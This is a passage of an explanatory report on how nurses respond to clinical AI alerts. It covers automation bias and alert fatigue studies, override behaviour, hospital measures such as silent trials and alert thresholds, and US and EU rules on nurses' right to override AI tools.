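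The ranges describe the best and worst predictions, so a hospital would also need to know how often each occurs. If a tool gave only these two kinds of prediction and badly misled nurses on one patient in ten, their average performance would still be about 43% higher than without AI, using the middle of each range. The average would stay higher until the tool misled them on more than a third of patients. Morey and colleagues object to judging tools by averages because a good average can hide a rare failure that kills someone.

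The nurses and the algorithm also had different strengths, so in principle each could have covered for the other. Some cases that were difficult for the algorithm were easy for participants working without AI, but a wrong prediction made participants misjudge them. A follow-up analysis suggests that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants interpreted the rest of the screen, and do not blame laziness or a decision to leave the work to the computer. If so, telling nurses to be careful will probably not help much.

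### From students to experienced nurses

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the students took part through a course activity, and most were undergraduates. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but it included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to give a firm estimate for a nurse with 20 years in intensive care. Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Other experiments suggest that experience and training reduce the harm from wrong advice but don't eliminate it.

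The best evidence on practising nurses comes from a German study by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, published in 2024. They asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians to decide from photographs of chronic wounds whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge. Participants judged six images alone, then six with a recommendation from AI. Half the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned participants that this could happen. Those with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it. Nurses agreed with 39% and physicians with 38%, but the gap grew to about nine percentage points after the researchers adjusted for training and other differences. Participants who considered the system more useful agreed with more of its wrong recommendations.

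A later paper used the same task with 223 physicians and nurses, possibly including many of the same people. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) report that the odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct. The difference in accuracy is smaller than tenfold. If participants with wrong advice were right 40% of the time, for example, ten times the odds would make them right 87% of the time with correct advice. Longer work experience raised the odds of a correct decision by 89%, a much smaller effect than that of correct advice.

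Experiments with doctors found a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

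Experience may also make clinicians more willing to accept good advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with help from a made-up AI tool. The researchers used one ratio for being drawn towards wrong diagnoses and another for keeping a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. Values above 1 meant a harmful effect. Medical students scored 1.4 on the first and 1.1 on the second, while doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9 and 0.68.

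All of these people worked from a screen, as Kaiser's remote nurses do when they review an alert, so the Ohio State result applies more directly to remote nurses than to a bedside nurse, who can look at the patient and ask him questions. Adam Hart, for example, refused to give the fluids at St. Rose because he had seen a dialysis catheter. A bedside nurse also has other patients, interruptions and sometimes a charge nurse waiting for her to comply, while the students could consider one case at a time. She also uses the same tool for months, and this could teach her which of its warnings to discount or just make her used to it.

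An experienced bedside nurse would probably be harder to mislead than the students were, at least about a patient she has just examined. She is more at risk of being misled about patients she has not seen for two hours, because she too relies on the screen for them.

### Explanations

Many tools now give a reason for their output. CONCERN and TriageGO show the factors behind a score, and other software colours the part of an image that most affected its answer. Limongi argues that an alert should show why it appeared and how uncertain it is, so that the nurse can judge it instead of obeying or ignoring it. This makes sense in simple cases. If a high score rests on a heart rate of 190 and the nurse can see that a sensor has come loose, she can dismiss the score.

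The Ohio State experiment tested the idea and found little benefit. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone moved participants in the same directions as the predictions, but less strongly, so they too could mislead. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that any effect of the annotations was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator". A nurse can understand the bar at a glance but has to read the annotations and compare them with it. A less prominent bar, or one that appeared only after the nurse had read the annotations, might have had less influence, but the experiment tested neither.

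Research on other clinicians is not much more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. When the software also marked the areas of the scan behind each prediction, accuracy reached 88.5%, an increase too small to rule out chance. The neurosurgeons completed the three conditions in that order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

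In another study in the review, 118 people without medical expertise compared types of explanation. They preferred counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Counterfactuals scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But more trust is harmful when the AI is wrong, and a satisfied user may be less likely to notice the error.

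A study can test whether explanations protect people from wrong AI advice only if it includes wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so its favourable result can't answer this question. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, included wrong advice and gave participants coloured maps of the image along with the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained about the same from correct advice but lost 9.6 points from wrong advice. The maps did not prevent wrong advice from lowering accuracy, though they may have reduced the effect.

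Explanations could still be useful for other reasons, such as helping a nurse tell a doctor why she is calling, but the evidence does not support relying on them to guard against wrong advice. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) makes the same point about the university's experiment.

### Nurses who intend to override alerts

The experiments above mostly examined people who follow wrong advice. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite tendency at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Between January and March 2025, they surveyed 239 nurses, or 88% of those they approached. The hospital had begun to introduce AI tools that scored risk, reordered task lists and suggested text for the record. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training or orientation on any of these tools.

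The researchers measured nurses' intention to override the AI by describing eight situations and asking how likely they would be to dismiss or change its recommendation. In one, a risk score marks a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates how likely she would be to dismiss the alert and carry on with her plan. Each answer scores 1 to 5, so totals run from 8 to 40. Other questions covered alert fatigue, workload, sleep, resilience, moral distress and psychological safety. Moral distress is the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can question a decision or admit a mistake without being punished.

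Alert fatigue had the strongest link with the intention to override:

| Level of alert fatigue | Average override intention (8 to 40) | Likely to leave their job within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.4 | 13% |
| Medium | 13.7 | 27% |
| High | 18.9 | 42% |

Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between fatigue and override intention. The link through moral distress was weaker among nurses who reported more psychological safety. A nurse who can tell a colleague "I think this alert is wrong" may have less need to dismiss it quietly, although the survey can't show whether this is why. Together, the measured factors explained 34% of the variation in override intention. Age, sex and education made no clear difference once the other factors were taken into account.

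The link with fatigue arises partly because the two scales overlap. The fatigue scale includes a question about whether nurses dismiss alerts without fully reading them, which is close to what the override scale measures. The influence could also run the other way, because a nurse who already distrusts the software will probably find its messages more tiring. Clej and colleagues collected all the answers at one time and say that their results show associations, not causes.

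They also divide the nurses into "over-trusting" (27%), "balanced" (41%) and "AI-resistant" (32%) groups, but the method does not fully justify these names. A statistical program grouped the nurses by fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and psychological safety, and the researchers named the groups afterwards based on each group's attitudes to AI. The "over-trusting" nurses were the least burdened and had the lowest override intention, but nobody tested whether they would follow wrong advice. Even the nurses with high alert fatigue averaged 18.9 on override intention, well below the scale's midpoint of 24, so most surveyed nurses did not intend to override very often.

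More importantly, none of these figures measures actual overrides. The hospital could not supply logs of how many alerts each nurse received or what she did about them. A nurse who says she would dismiss an alert may hesitate when the patient is in front of her and her name will be in the record, while one who answers "unlikely" may still dismiss many alerts in practice. Some nurses may also have given the answer they thought a hospital would want, even though the survey was anonymous.

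In an experiment published in October 2026, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The averages don't show whether participants accepted advice they doubted, or whether some spotted the errors and others did not.

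### Right and wrong overrides

Choudhury and colleagues knew which recommendations were wrong, so the table groups their results by whether the advice was correct and whether participants followed it. It leaves out 50 cases with no recorded answer within the 45-second limit, which applied to half the participants. The researchers counted those cases as rejections in their main results.

| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
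|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 568 | 86 | 654 |
| Wrong advice | 374 | 350 | 724 |
| Total | 942 | 436 | 1,378 |

Participants overrode the advice 32% of the time, and 350 of those 436 overrides (80%) were right (see table). The bigger problem was that they followed 374 wrong recommendations. Overall, they made the right choice in 918 cases (67%), while the AI was right in only 47%. The experiment had no round without AI, so it doesn't show how they would have done alone.

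These numbers would differ on a ward. The researchers deliberately made more than half the recommendations wrong, and after each case they told participants whether the advice had been correct, which hospital software can rarely do. Participants also had to make a diagnosis, which most registered nurses don't usually do. They came from a paid online panel that relied on self-reported qualifications.

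Two wards can have the same override rate and very different results. Suppose that each gets 100 sepsis alerts, of which 20 are correct, and that nurses on both wards override 80:

| | Correct alerts followed | Correct alerts overridden | False alerts followed | False alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ward | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Second ward | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

On the first ward, nurses examine each patient and judge every one correctly. On the second, they dismiss four out of five alerts without looking at the patient, and 16 patients with sepsis wait for treatment. A manager who saw only the 80% override rate might suspect alert fatigue on both wards or on neither. Checking a sample of the overrides would not help much if she judged them as a group, because 64 of the second ward's 80 overrides were also correct. She would have to look separately at how nurses responded to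 the correct alerts.

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a formula for the share of decisions that end in an error:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

R is the share of advice the nurse follows, A is the AI's accuracy, and p is how often she is right when she relies on her own judgement. Suppose two nurses each follow 60% of the advice from a tool that is right 80% of the time, and override the other 40%. Each makes 12 errors per 100 decisions by following wrong advice. If the first nurse is right in 90% of her overrides, she adds four errors, for a total of 16. If the second is right in 60%, she adds 16, for a total of 28, even though she overrides the tool just as often.

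In this form, the formula assumes that a nurse is equally likely to follow good and bad advice. Choudhury and colleagues' participants did better than that, following 87% of the correct recommendations and 52% of the wrong ones. Tajima also tries a version that allows for nurses who catch mistakes. His best-known results are thresholds, such as that the AI would have to be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10% when novices make complex decisions. He calls these thresholds illustrative, which is fair because he estimated reliance from experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates. The 89% also comes from a simpler version of the model, which assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right.

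Filling in such a table for its own alerts is harder for a hospital than it was for the researchers. The hospital has to find out later whether each alert was correct and what the nurse meant by each click. If a nurse closes a sepsis alert and goes straight to the patient, the log may record that she dismissed the alert, even though she didn't override it.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias on the same ward

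Limongi thinks that alert fatigue, which makes nurses ignore software, and automation bias, which makes them rely on it too much, both come from how well a system fits people's limited attention. His examples involve two different nurses, but one nurse could easily experience both on the same shift.

At the University of Michigan, about seven in eight alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model were false, while about 95% of patients without an alert did not develop sepsis. A nurse who learned from this experience might stop hurrying to alerts and feel reassured by their absence. Both habits would seem sensible, although the absence of an alert was reassuring mainly because sepsis is uncommon. But they could delay care for the septic patients the model flagged and for the larger number it missed.

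Alert fatigue can also lead to automation bias when a hospital adds software to sort the alarms. Morey and colleagues imagine a night nurse on an understaffed surgical ward where alarms have been going off for hours, most of them false. She has no time to check every alarm herself, so when an AI dashboard marks one patient as low-risk, she relies on it and moves on to others. Minutes later, his oxygen falls dangerously low, and she discovers that the dashboard had missed a slow rise in his heart rate. Frequent false alarms make such a filter more useful, but they also make nurses less likely to notice its mistakes.

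Override logs capture only part of this. They record when a nurse dismisses a correct alert, but not when a nurse fails to act because no alert appeared. A hospital that raised its alert threshold would probably see fewer alerts and fewer overrides, and a manager might take this as a sign that nurses and software were working better together. But more patients with sepsis would go without an alert, and their nurses would have to notice the signs themselves.

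## Hospital measures to keep the decision with the nurse

The nurses in these experiments had no say in how the software worked or when it interrupted them. A hospital can let its own nurses help decide both before it builds or buys a tool. It can also test the tool locally, limit the number of alerts, protect nurses who disagree with the tool, and switch it off if it fails. These measures take staff time, and there is little evidence for some of them.

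### A pressure-injury tool proposed by a nurse

In 2022, Maria "Vickee" Sevillano, a wound-care specialist at The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, attended an online talk about AI and then asked Robbie Freeman, who leads the health system's digital work, whether software could predict bedsores. Any Mount Sinai employee can propose an AI project, according to This Week Health's *Making the Experience Better*. Data scientists then shadowed the wound-care nurses to learn how they worked. According to Mount Sinai, Sevillano checked the prediction model every day for four months on two pilot wards, and the team adjusted it before adding five more wards. *Pressure Injury AI and Quality Improvement Tools* (Caceres and Nguyen, 2025) reports that the model was running on 20 wards at the hospital by September 2025. Freeman told Scientific American that adoption is high partly because Sevillano trains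 her colleagues herself.

High adoption doesn't show that the predictions are good. *Electronic-Medical-Record-Driven Machine Learning Predictive Model for Hospital-Acquired Pressure Injuries* (2025) compares the model with the Braden scale at five Mount Sinai hospitals. The developers trained the model at the first hospital and used the same threshold at all five:

| Hospital | Sensitivity, Braden | Sensitivity, model | Positive predictive value, Braden | Positive predictive value, model |
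|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Mount Sinai Hospital | 42% | 74% | 18% | 27% |
| Morningside | 50% | 54% | 3% | 9% |
| Brooklyn | 65% | 38% | 19% | 29% |
| West | 54% | 42% | 14% | 20% |
| Beth Israel | 52% | 56% | 14% | 21% |

The paper claims the model was more sensitive than the Braden scale at every hospital, but in its results the model caught fewer of the patients who developed sores at Brooklyn and West. There were few injuries, so these sensitivity figures are uncertain. The model still ranked Brooklyn's patients by risk about as well as those at its home hospital (AUROC 0.84 and 0.83), which suggests the threshold was too high for Brooklyn. Mount Sinai began a pilot on two Brooklyn wards in July 2025, and Caceres and Nguyen's slides do not mention a new threshold.

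The Braden results also depend on the cut-off. The researchers counted only totals under 12 as a warning, well below the usual cut-off of 18. Using 18 would have missed fewer sores but flagged most of the patients, whose median score was about 15.

### Whether the tool prevents bedsores

Mount Sinai's *Nursing and AI Team Up Against Pressure Wounds* reports a 9% increase in patients discharged without a pressure injury on the pilot wards. This is a before-and-after comparison, with no patient numbers or results from other wards over the same period.

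Caceres and Nguyen report a 102% increase in the percentage of high-risk patients discharged without a new sore, and $18 million saved, but these figures are harder to interpret. If the percentage doubled, at least half of the high-risk patients must previously have developed new sores. If the figure counts patients, the expansion from two wards to 20 could explain it. In a video, Mount Sinai puts the extra cost of each injury at $12,000 to $45,000, so $18 million would mean about 400 to 1,500 injuries prevented.

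Mount Sinai was also getting better at finding sores that patients already had on arrival. A sore that nobody documents within 24 hours of admission counts as hospital-acquired. Emergency department nurses began dedicated skin checks, and the number of "hospital-acquired" sores discovered within a day or two of admission fell from 70 in 2023 to eight in 2025 (probably a partial year). Correct labelling is useful, but it lowers the hospital's count without preventing sores.

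Mount Sinai could get a better answer from data it probably already has. The tool reached the wards at different times, so researchers could compare wards that had it with wards that didn't have it yet, as was done at Kaiser.

Sevillano's involvement probably made the tool easier to use, and it let her correct errors before her colleagues saw them. Her involvement doesn't mean that nurses shape every tool at Mount Sinai. An AI agent called Sofiya phones patients there before heart procedures, and the hospital says the agent saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, told the New York City Council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work.

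### Buying an alert and testing it unseen

Few hospitals can build their own software, so nurses' first chance to influence a tool usually comes when the hospital buys it. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, interviews the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, the parent organisation of the American Nurses Association (ANA). Goettl wants to involve both informatics nurses, who know how a sepsis alert, for example, moves through the EHR, and bedside nurses, who know what happens when it arrives in the middle of an assessment. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that he had staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer there objected.

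Buyers should ask how the vendor tested the alert and whether the vendor will adjust it for local patients. Both questions come from *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems and technology companies.

The hospital can then run a silent trial, in which the software scores real patients but the staff caring for them don't see the results. This shows whether a model that worked on the vendor's records fails on local patients or on charts nurses are still filling in. The large differences in Epic's sepsis thresholds between health systems, and Mount Sinai's results at Brooklyn, are good evidence that hospitals need such a test. Because staff don't see the alerts, the alerts can't prompt them to give the antibiotics that researchers later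 count as proof of sepsis.

The hospital needs about 92 septic patients in the trial to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points. That takes about five weeks if it treats 20 a week, but a small hospital with two a week would need almost a year and might do better to pool its results with others. Clinicians also have to decide which patients really had sepsis, and reviewing 300 charts at 15 minutes each would take them 75 hours. The trial can't measure how nurses will respond once they see the alerts.

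### A threshold based on nurses' workload

A threshold that looks reasonable to a data scientist can produce more alerts than nurses can answer. Suppose the hospital has 60 nurses on each of two daily shifts, and the silent trial gives these weekly results:

| Threshold | Alerts | Correct alerts | Septic patients missed | Shifts between alerts for one nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
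| Middle | 120 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| High | 40 | 8 | 12 | 21 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches four more septic patients but produces 80 more alerts, or 20 per extra patient. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches another four, with 45 more alerts for each. At 15 minutes per alert, that is about 11 hours of nursing time per extra patient. That might be worthwhile for sepsis, but the hospital should make the choice openly and give nurses time to handle the alerts.

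The limit on alerts should cover all of a hospital's tools together, because ten tools that each alert a nurse every third shift would give her three or four alerts per shift. The workload also depends on who receives the alerts. Even at the middle threshold, answering all of them would take a single rapid response nurse more than four hours of her day. Kaiser's remote nurses take on some of this work by reading the chart first.

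Neither the CONCERN trial nor the Romanian survey of alert fatigue compared different limits on alerts per shift, so nobody knows how many are too many. The drawback of a higher threshold is easier to see, because the "missed" column shows the patients the tool would fail to flag.

### Checks by patient group

A tool can perform well on average but poorly for some patients. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes a study of a widely used algorithm that gave Black patients the same risk score as white patients who were less sick. The algorithm used past health costs to estimate how sick patients were, and Black patients had received less care. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a JAMA Viewpoint on the Joint Commission's guidance, lists local testing and regular bias audits among the recommended steps.

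Such an audit can fail if the records share the tool's bias. Early pressure injuries are harder to see on dark skin. If nurses miss them, a model trained on nurses' notes may rate these patients as low risk, and an audit based on the same notes would miss the error. Someone has to examine the patients separately. Ascension (2026), a large US health system, measured severe pressure injuries by skin tone in monthly assessments and says it has closed the gap between light- and dark-skinned patients. That programme did not involve AI, but hospitals could use the same kind of data to check a prediction tool.

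The main obstacle to checking a tool's accuracy by race or skin tone is the small number of injuries. The Mount Sinai paper reports accuracy by hospital but not for these groups. Its Brooklyn group had 59 injuries, and about a quarter of the patients were Black. If injuries were equally common across racial groups, about 15 would have been in Black patients, and if the tool missed one more of those, its sensitivity for Black patients would fall by about seven percentage points. A hospital would usually have to combine data from several years or sites to have enough cases.

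### From alert to treatment

Once nurses can see the alert, each item that triggered it should link to the original chart entry. A nurse who reads "heart rate 118 at 14:10" may remember that the patient had just walked back from the bathroom. Links also help nurses spot typing errors and old results. They would have helped with the BioButton at UC Davis, whose alerts Melissa Beebe called "vague". The experiments on explanations give little reason to expect links to protect nurses from wrong advice in general, and opening them takes time. Links can't show information that nobody has charted, such as the dialysis catheter in Adam Hart's patient.

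A nurse or doctor should examine the patient before a treatment protocol starts. Perrone reports that hospitals use predictions to direct nurses' care "sometimes before they've evaluated the patient themselves." How much this matters depends on the treatment. Mount Sinai advertises that its bedsore tool can identify patients before a nurse has seen them. A false alert from that tool would probably lead, at worst, to unnecessary turning or a special mattress, but a large dose of fluid can cause serious harm.

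The examination delays treatment, by a few minutes if the nurse is free and much longer if she isn't. The protocol therefore needs a backup, such as a call to the charge nurse if nobody has reached the patient within ten minutes. The evidence for requiring an examination before treatment is indirect. Kaiser's programme included a nurse's assessment between the alert and treatment and still had lower mortality, but the study did not compare it with automatic treatment.

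A nurse who examines the patient and disagrees with an AI tool must be able to say so without punishment. Only a minority of nurses in the Black Book Research poll felt safe overriding AI. The hospital can promise not to discipline a nurse for disagreeing, while still holding her responsible for examining the patient and calling a doctor if she is unsure. Some overrides will be wrong and will harm patients. A written hospital policy is also weaker than a law or contract, because managers can change it.

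### What a required click records

Hospitals often try to make sure nurses think about an alert by requiring a click or a signature. A sepsis alert might stay on screen until the nurse chooses "agree" or "disagree". If agreeing takes two seconds and disagreeing requires a written reason that takes two minutes, a nurse who is behind on giving medicines will be tempted to agree, as Limongi warns.

Requiring nurses to click a "patient assessed" button doesn't ensure that they have time to assess the patient. If a proper check takes four minutes and a nurse gets eight alerts during a shift, she needs 32 minutes. If she has only 12, she can check three patients properly, but she will still click the button eight times because she can't return to the chart otherwise. The hospital's records will then show that a human reviewed every alert. If one of the other five patients deteriorates, the click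 may also make her look responsible for an assessment she had no time to do.

Training is a commonly proposed measure. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*, Michelle Charles of Parkview Health in Indiana warns that untrained clinicians may not recognise faulty suggestions. In the German wound-care experiment, certified training reduced agreement with wrong advice but did not eliminate it, and training does not give a nurse the missing 20 minutes.

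A hospital would do well to remove the least useful alerts, make disagreeing with an alert as quick as agreeing, and require nurses to examine the patient only when the alert can lead to treatment. It could then check whether nurses charted new observations between receiving an alert and responding to it. Nurses sometimes chart observations late, so this measure is imperfect and is better for finding overloaded shifts than for judging individual nurses.

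### Reviewing disagreements

If nobody reads the overrides, the software repeats its mistakes and nurses learn that reporting them is pointless. At Mount Sinai, nurses tell the developers when a prediction seems right or wrong, and the developers use this feedback to retrain the model. A nurse's opinion at the time isn't always reliable, though, because good care can make a correct prediction look wrong, as with Kaiser's alerts.

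For the sepsis alert, a small group could meet weekly to review 20 cases, including some where the nurse agreed with the alert and some where a septic patient triggered no alert. At ten minutes per case, each meeting would take a little over three hours. The group needs a bedside nurse and a doctor. It should probably not include the manager who writes the nurses' appraisals, or nurses may stop recording their disagreement with the alert.

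Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident systems and share these reports confidentially with an independent organisation. An organisation that collected reports from 50 hospitals could notice a pattern in a rare fault that a single hospital might see once and dismiss as bad luck. Reporting is voluntary, so an absence of reports would not show that a tool was safe.

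### A rule for switching the tool off

Hospitals can be slow to abandon software after they have paid for it and trained staff to use it. A rule written before launch that says when to switch the tool off makes it easier to abandon. The sepsis alert had a positive predictive value of 10% at the middle threshold, so the hospital might switch it off if that value stays below 8% for two months in a row. With about 520 alerts a month, chance alone would push the value below 8% in about one month out of 15, but very rarely in two consecutive months. The hospital also needs a minimum sensitivity, because a tool's alerts can stay accurate while it misses more and more patients. A major software update should trigger a new silent trial.

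UC Davis's decision to drop the BioButton shows that a hospital can withdraw a tool after adopting it. The hospital had kept its existing monitors running alongside the device, so it could compare the two and go back to the monitors alone. Running both cost money and gave nurses two sets of alarms for a year. Withdrawing a tool may be harder where staff have come to depend on it, as in a triage department with few experienced nurses.

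The Joint Commission's guidance recommends regular monitoring but sets no performance threshold below which a hospital should stop using a tool. It also suggests that hospitals check administrative and documentation tools less often than those that guide clinical decisions. This makes sense for billing software, but tools that draft shift notes or score patient acuity could easily be put in the same category, even though their output affects patients.

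### Professional bodies and the union

The professional bodies agree that AI should support nurses' judgement but differ on who has to act. The ANA's 2022 position, as the American Academy of Nursing summarises it, is that technology must supplement nurses' judgement, not replace it. The ANA's code of ethics adds that nurses should have a voice in health systems' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nursing Practice* (Santelli, 2026), a paper from the ANA's New York branch, calls for nurses to help develop and select tools and to sit on oversight committees. It also states that a nurse is "ultimately responsible" for her practice, which is hard on a nurse whose hospital ignored her advice about the tool.

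In its February 2026 statement, the Academy puts more of the duty on hospitals. It asks them to assess how a tool will affect nurses' work before introducing it, and to include nurses in procurement and later monitoring. It also calls for clear ways to escalate conflicts between AI and clinical judgement, and warns that such tools can create hidden work and "subtle forms of productivity surveillance". Its demand for "human-in-the-loop" oversight in every AI policy is less useful on its own, because a hospital could claim to meet it with the click described above.

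The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance gives the most practical detail on governance, testing and data security. None of its seven elements is a right to override the AI tool, and staff are among the groups that "could" join the governance team. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes the guidance as non-binding. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* quotes a statement that hospitals may interpret it flexibly. That flexibility helps small hospitals, but it also lets a reluctant hospital do very little.

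National Nurses United wants nurses to have more control before hospitals deploy AI tools. Its executive director, Bonnie Castillo, told a US Senate forum that health systems were using AI "in attempts to outsource, devalue, deskill, and automate" nursing work, according to American Nurse. If that is the employer's aim, giving a nurse a seat on its committee offers little protection, because managers can outvote the nurse.

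Beebe's union contract gave her a weaker form of control over the BioButton, the right to request a formal discussion before the launch. Nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to alerts. She says managers had few clear answers, and the hospital went ahead anyway. A right to delay the launch until managers had answered might have spared nurses some of the useless alerts. But the union also has jobs and staffing to defend, and with a veto it could block a tool that helps patients.

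### The case for speed and standard protocols

Hospital leaders can reply that waiting also harms patients. If Kaiser's alerts save 520 lives a year, keeping them silent for four months would lead to about 170 more deaths, or 70 at the study's lower limit. For a tool no better than the first version of Epic's sepsis model, the same delay would do patients little harm and spare nurses many false alerts. A hospital doesn't know in advance which kind it has bought, but it can make the silent trial shorter for a tool with good independent evidence and longer for one with only the vendor's figures. The Joint Commission and CHAI also prefer voluntary reporting, partly because they fear that a "stifling regulatory burden" would limit innovation.

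Software can also detect a pattern that a busy nurse might miss. Goettl gives the example of a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm may go off only at the last reading, while a model could respond to the rise.

Mount Sinai's emergency departments offer some support for standard protocols. Staff there found 460 existing pressure injuries before the dedicated skin checks began and 877 during the pilot. The two periods may not be fully comparable, but the increase suggests that staff had missed many sores when each nurse decided whether to check. The checks took 12 to 16 hours of nursing time a day. The protocol required nurses to look at the patient, which is safe even when unnecessary. A hospital can likewise require an examination after a sepsis alert and leave the decision about fluids to the people who did the examination.

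## Laws, contracts and liability

A nurse who disagrees with a tool may want to know which protections hospital managers can't take away by rewriting a policy. As of early December 2026, most US rules on these tools apply to the companies that sell them or the hospitals that use them, and few give nurses rights they can enforce themselves.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
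|---|---|---|
| FDA's test for decision support software | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 | The FDA |
| Ban on discrimination through decision support tools (45 CFR 92.210) | In force | The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights |
| Transparency requirements for predictive tools in EHRs | In force until December 28, 2026 | The federal health IT office |
| Right to Override Act | Senate bill, not passed | Two federal departments, the states and, for retaliation, the nurse |
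| California's AB 2575 | Vetoed on September 30, 2026 | Would have been the state Labor Commissioner |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, with duties starting in December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities |

### May I refuse the tool's advice?

A nurse can generally refuse to act on advice she believes would harm a patient, because her licence makes her responsible for her own practice. It is less certain that she can refuse and keep her job.

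Some states, including Texas, protect nurses who refuse certain orders. The Texas nursing board's rules require a nurse to question an order that she has reason to believe is contraindicated. The state's Occupations Code prohibits employers from punishing a nurse who refuses to break the board's rules, as long as she gives that reason when she refuses. A Texas nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, as Adam Hart did in Nevada, would have a good argument under this law. A triage nurse who kept a patient at level 3 against the software's advice would have a weaker one, since neither her level nor the software's would clearly break a rule.

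No federal law specifically protects a nurse who overrides software. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts told a Senate hearing that he hears from nurses who cannot override clinical software without permission, according to MeriTalk. On October 9, 2025, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require an employer that uses an artificial intelligence clinical decision support system (AI/CDSS) to have a policy letting a nurse "override an AI/CDSS output in a timely manner" when she judges this appropriate for the patient. The bill's definition of AI/CDSS includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines, so it would probably cover a simple early warning score as well as a trained model.

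The employer could not fire, demote or discipline a nurse, or give her a worse schedule or performance review, for an override that complied with the policy. The health department's Office for Civil Rights would enforce the duty to have a policy, and the Labor Department would enforce the ban on retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. State attorneys general could sue over either. The nurse could sue in federal court over retaliation, but not merely because her hospital had no override policy.

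The bill would also require a committee on these tools with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union representatives where there is a union. This is much firmer than the voluntary guidance for hospitals, under which staff "could" join the governance team. PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *Right to Override Act* (2025), still listed it as in committee in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

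California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2575, at the end of August 2026. The bill would have made it state policy that workers providing direct patient care are free to use their professional judgement within their scope of practice. Workers whose employers retaliated could have complained to the Labor Commissioner. The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) analyses an April version that also required hospitals to notify users of decision support software that they could override it. The governor vetoed the bill on September 30, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026). Another bill from the California Nurses Association, AB 1979, reached him at the same time, so nurses in California may want to check whether it became law.

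### What changes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act includes an override duty that is law but does not apply yet. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article mentions by name), and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who needs a manager's permission to reject a score would not seem to have that authority.

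Under the EU AI Act, the hospital chooses who oversees the system. If it names a doctor or an informatics manager, the bedside nurse has no clear right under Article 14 to override the system. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, but refusing to follow an alert is not the same as reporting a breach.

Tools become high-risk by two main routes, each with its own start date after a 2026 amendment delayed both:

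- The Act lists some uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The duties for these start on December 2, 2027.
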